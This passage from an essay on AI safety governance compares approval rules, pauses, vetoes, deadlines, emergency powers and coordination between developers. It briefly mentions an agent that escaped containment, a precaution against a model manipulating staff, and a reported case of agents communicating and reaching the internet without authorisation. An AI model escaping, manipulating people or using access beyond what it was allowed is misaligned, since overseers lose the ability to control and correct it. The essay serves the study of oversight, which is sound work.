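| | Simple majority | Five votes of seven | Committee and safety body | Company alone, with published reasons | Government licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies evidence | Managers | Managers | Managers and the body's own staff | Managers and outside assessors | The developer and official or licensed testers |
| Who can start | Four members | Five members | Both bodies together | A named executive | The developer, once the agency approves |
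| Who can stop | Four members | Four members | Either body | The executive | The agency or the developer |
| Time needed | A week | A week, or three if the vote fails | Two to three weeks | A few days | 30 to 60 days |
| Deadlock | A tie blocks approval | Three opponents block approval | Only what both accept goes ahead | None | Depends on the legal default if the agency is late |
| Who answers for a mistake | The committee | The committee, including a minority that blocks | Each body for its own verdict | The executive | The agency for its verdict, the developer for its evidence |
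| How to capture it | Control the briefing or the deciding seat | Control the briefing, or call the decision routine | Control the body's staff, access or list of powers | Give vague reasons or choose friendly assessors | Influence officials through expertise, jobs or politics |
| The paused run | Resumes on Friday | Stays paused for now | Resumes in two weeks if the repairs hold | Resumes on Friday | Resumes after 30 days if the agency is satisfied |
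| The release | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Security teams now, the public later if no variant turns up | Goes ahead | Goes ahead after 60 days if the agency is satisfied |

If the last ten repairs hold and nobody finds a variant, the managers will have been right. The company will then have lost two weeks of training and three weeks of public sales under joint approval, or one month of training and two months of sales under the licence. For the training run, a supermajority achieves much the same as joint approval without a second institution. For the release, the safety body makes a real difference, because only its members had reason to give the assessors' doubts more weight than the managers' briefing.

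### Which steps need approval

A safety body can refuse only the decisions its rules require it to review. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board of her government project to approve the training of a large model each time a run would cross a new threshold of computing power. Developers already use similar steps for testing. In the safety frameworks she compared in 2025, OpenAI tested after every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would therefore require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

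Computing power is fairly easy to measure, which makes it a good trigger. But neither of the invented decisions crosses a compute threshold, because the run is no larger than before the incident and the model up for release has already finished training. Hastings-Woodhouse adds checkpoints after the pre-training run, before internal deployment and whenever a model gains access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical teams must present a safety case and the board must approve it by a supermajority. An agent that had just escaped would have to pass such a checkpoint before it got its tools back.

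Sastry and colleagues describe a way to enforce approvals in hardware. AI chips would begin a very large job only after several parties, such as a regulator and independent auditors, had signed it with cryptographic keys. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that require more than one authorised person to open. With such a lock, an impatient manager could not restart the run on Thursday night. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

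The parties who sign would also need to know a lot about the run, much of it commercially secret. Cryptographic proofs might confirm a claim, such as the size of the run, without revealing anything else, but they probably couldn't show that a repair to a test environment will remain effective.

### Stopping and restarting

Stopping a training run should be easier than starting one, at least for a short time. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run by contacting a senior colleague on duty. That colleague carries out the order and has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, they take it to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. If nobody has resolved the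 matter by then, only the board can decide whether to resume the run or extend the pause.

Longer pauses require more senior approval mostly because they cost more. Suppose an hour's pause costs $100,000 and might prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above one in 10,000, so an engineer who is merely uneasy should order it. A two-week pause costs about $34 million and is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 3%, which calls for evidence and people who can weigh it.

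An employee might abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly, but she doubts that this would be fast enough in an emergency. Since others must approve any pause longer than an hour, a saboteur could do only limited damage before somebody noticed the repeated pauses. The greater danger is probably that an engineer who sees something odd at night decides not to raise it.

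### What the safety body may veto

A body that can refuse a release for any reason could use the threat of refusal to influence other decisions, such as those about prices, customers or foreign policy. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board as far as possible to technical safety, leaving others to decide how to use a model or whether to negotiate with a rival country. In the invented release, the safety body could refuse because attackers can get past the filters, but not because it disliked one of the customers.

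The limit is hard to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes there is no clear line, since fear of a rival can change how much risk a board will accept. Even "safe enough" combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger is worth accepting. In a 1983 report she cites, America's National Research Council wanted to separate the two clearly so that people's preferences would not distort their estimates.

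For a developer, this suggests that the law or the board should set the acceptable level of risk before anyone sees the test results, and that the safety body should judge only whether the evidence shows the risk is within that level. A determined member could still exaggerate the risk to get the answer she wanted. This would be harder if the body had to publish its estimate and say what evidence would change it.

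### Deadlines and defaults

A reviewer with no deadline can block a model by never deciding. But a deadline needs a default outcome if the reviewer misses it, and whoever benefits from that default has a reason to waste time. If the default is approval, the developer can send thousands of pages a few days before the deadline, and if it is refusal, a cautious reviewer can keep asking questions until time runs out. The review period should start when the developer has supplied everything on a list fixed in advance, and the reviewer should get one extension. After that, a paused run could stay paused briefly while an appeal panel decided.

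To judge how long a review should take, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. If a developer finishes a model every 60 days and one team needs 75 days to check each, the team falls another 15 days behind with every model, which adds up to a full generation every four models.

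A related proposal in Amodei's essay of 30 November would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. This would give the checkers time to catch a missed fault before it could spread to the successor.

The published times can warn of a problem but don't measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could also make the figures look better by counting building time from a later date or narrowing the review. The more useful half of the proposal is a completion rule, under which the developer says in advance what has to happen before its next step. If this developer had promised that outsiders would retest every repair before a restart, its committee would have had little to argue about. Developers can be slow to understand an incident. Engineers at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that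 some of their agents were communicating and accessing the internet without authorisation, but the company did not grasp the wider significance until an audit in July.

Approvals can also expire, as Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips that enforce an international agreement. Each set of rules would last perhaps three months, after which the chips would lock or fall back to a restrictive baseline that still permitted small jobs. If the countries could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single country could extract concessions by withholding its agreement.

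A safety body could approve a training run in the same way. The approval would lapse after three months. If the two bodies disagreed about renewing it, the run could continue for a few weeks without internet access and with fewer tools. This middle option between stopping the run and continuing it as before would be a suitable default for many disputes in which neither side has strong evidence.

### Overrides and emergency powers

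The invented safety body could be wrong, so the rules might let the committee override it. If a simple majority were enough, the veto would have no effect, since the committee has already voted yes. The rules could require six votes of seven for a step the company can reverse and allow no override for publishing weights. The committee's five votes would then be too few to put the cyber model on general sale.

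Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish every override with the name of the person responsible and the reason. They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to intervene. The second record matters because a supervisor who never uses a power attracts little criticism until something goes wrong. If the supervisor had allowed the same kind of repair three times before, an investigator would want to know why.

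For emergencies, they suggest a short stop that a supervisor inside the company can impose and only the independent body can extend, with a quick right of appeal. The expiry protects the company from a supervisor who is mistaken or has a grudge. But someone could get around the expiry by renewing a 72-hour stop ten times, for a total of about a month, so each renewal should require new evidence or more votes.

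The same limits should apply to emergency permission to go ahead. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in hospital software that the restricted model could help to repair, the government might reasonably want the hospitals' security teams to have the model that day, before the safety body has met. The permission should name those users and end after, say, 14 days, or a temporary exception could become an ordinary release that nobody approved. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn that governments' emergency uses of AI, such as contact tracing, can harden into permanent powers. They recommend automatic expiry and independent boards that can revoke an authorisation. They are writing about the state's power over citizens, but officials who can override a safety review would face much the same temptation to keep their emergency powers.

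### Whether many vetoes block progress

Sastry and colleagues object to their own proposal on the grounds that it gives every party with a veto enormous power over inventions that might help everyone. Well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects elsewhere, including some that served the aims of the people who created the vetoes. In the hypothetical release, a delay leaves ordinary software companies without a tool that could find their security flaws before an attacker does.

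Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, any *k* of *n* parties can approve, so no single party has a veto. In the earlier example, five independent committees that each held a veto blocked a safe model 49% of the time. If any four approvals were enough, that would fall to 12%, and the committees would still approve an unsafe model only about 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% figure is too optimistic for bodies that share evidence or training, but even a smaller drop in how often safe models are blocked would be useful.

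The effect of giving every party a veto also depends on what they must sign. If all of them must sign each training run, the most cautious party decides how much risk everyone takes, whereas the most risk-tolerant party decides if all of them must sign each new restriction, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme. People who fear a veto and people who want one may therefore have opposite rules in mind.

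Other drawbacks are easier to reduce. Three bodies that each need three weeks will take nine if they work in turn, but three if they work at the same time. Partial approvals, like the one for security teams, preserve some of the benefit. The veto needs to cover only a few decisions a year. These measures don't fully answer the objection, because mistaken refusals mostly go unnoticed. A safety body should have to estimate the benefits lost when it refuses, even if the estimates are poor.

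### Whether refusal hands the lead to rivals

If a developer waits, a competitor may release first. Whether this is a good reason to release a dangerous model depends on how likely the competitor is to cause the same harm anyway. In the earlier example, the model has a 5% risk, and a false approval is 100 times as bad for society as a false refusal. If a competitor might release an equally dangerous model regardless, refusal prevents only part of the expected harm, but it is still better for society unless the chance of that release is above 81%. This threshold is higher if the competitor's model would also bring the same benefits, because society then loses less from the refusal.

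The developer sees it differently because it loses the sales either way. It may still be able to accept a single delay. A company with a four-month lead that waits six weeks keeps more than half of it, but three such delays in a year would use it up. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. UA.News reports that the company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety, security and related work, but that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

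This is good evidence that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but weaker evidence that a developer would accept the same delay from a safety body it did not control, since Anthropic chose how long to delay and can end the delay itself.

The stronger reply is for developers to agree on a pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract whose binding stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as with some treaties, so that nobody has to go first. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. How far AI exceeds human intelligence would be much harder to measure than computing power. A contract would bind only its signatories, and a signatory facing an expensive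 stop could withdraw or move the run to another country.

Agreements between competitors may also be illegal. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down, which they say would make paid subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

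American antitrust officials doubt that safety work needs a special exemption. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department can review a proposed collaboration in advance. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government's 2014 policy on sharing cyber-threat information does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or timing of releases. Developers can probably exchange methods for containing agents with fairly little antitrust risk, but agreeing not to train before January would be risky unless the law required them to wait.

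That is a strong argument for legislation, and Amodei now makes it himself, saying that only law can ensure everyone complies. A statute would bind American developers that refuse to sign a contract, and it would remove most of the antitrust problem. But Congress has not passed one, and an American law would not bind foreign rivals.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth *W*, while losing it, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth nothing. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that doesn't, neither side gains by cheating as long as

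*W*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. Quick detection keeps that chance near one half because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. If *d* is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*W*, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*. With *W* at 1.5, a one in three risk of catastrophe is therefore enough, not two in three.

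The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win: if *W* is 2, the limit falls from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. If losing the race were worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the limit would be 61%. A country already far ahead may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning, it would expect 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement, so the other side would have to offer it better terms. The chips that would detect cheating were still only a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025.
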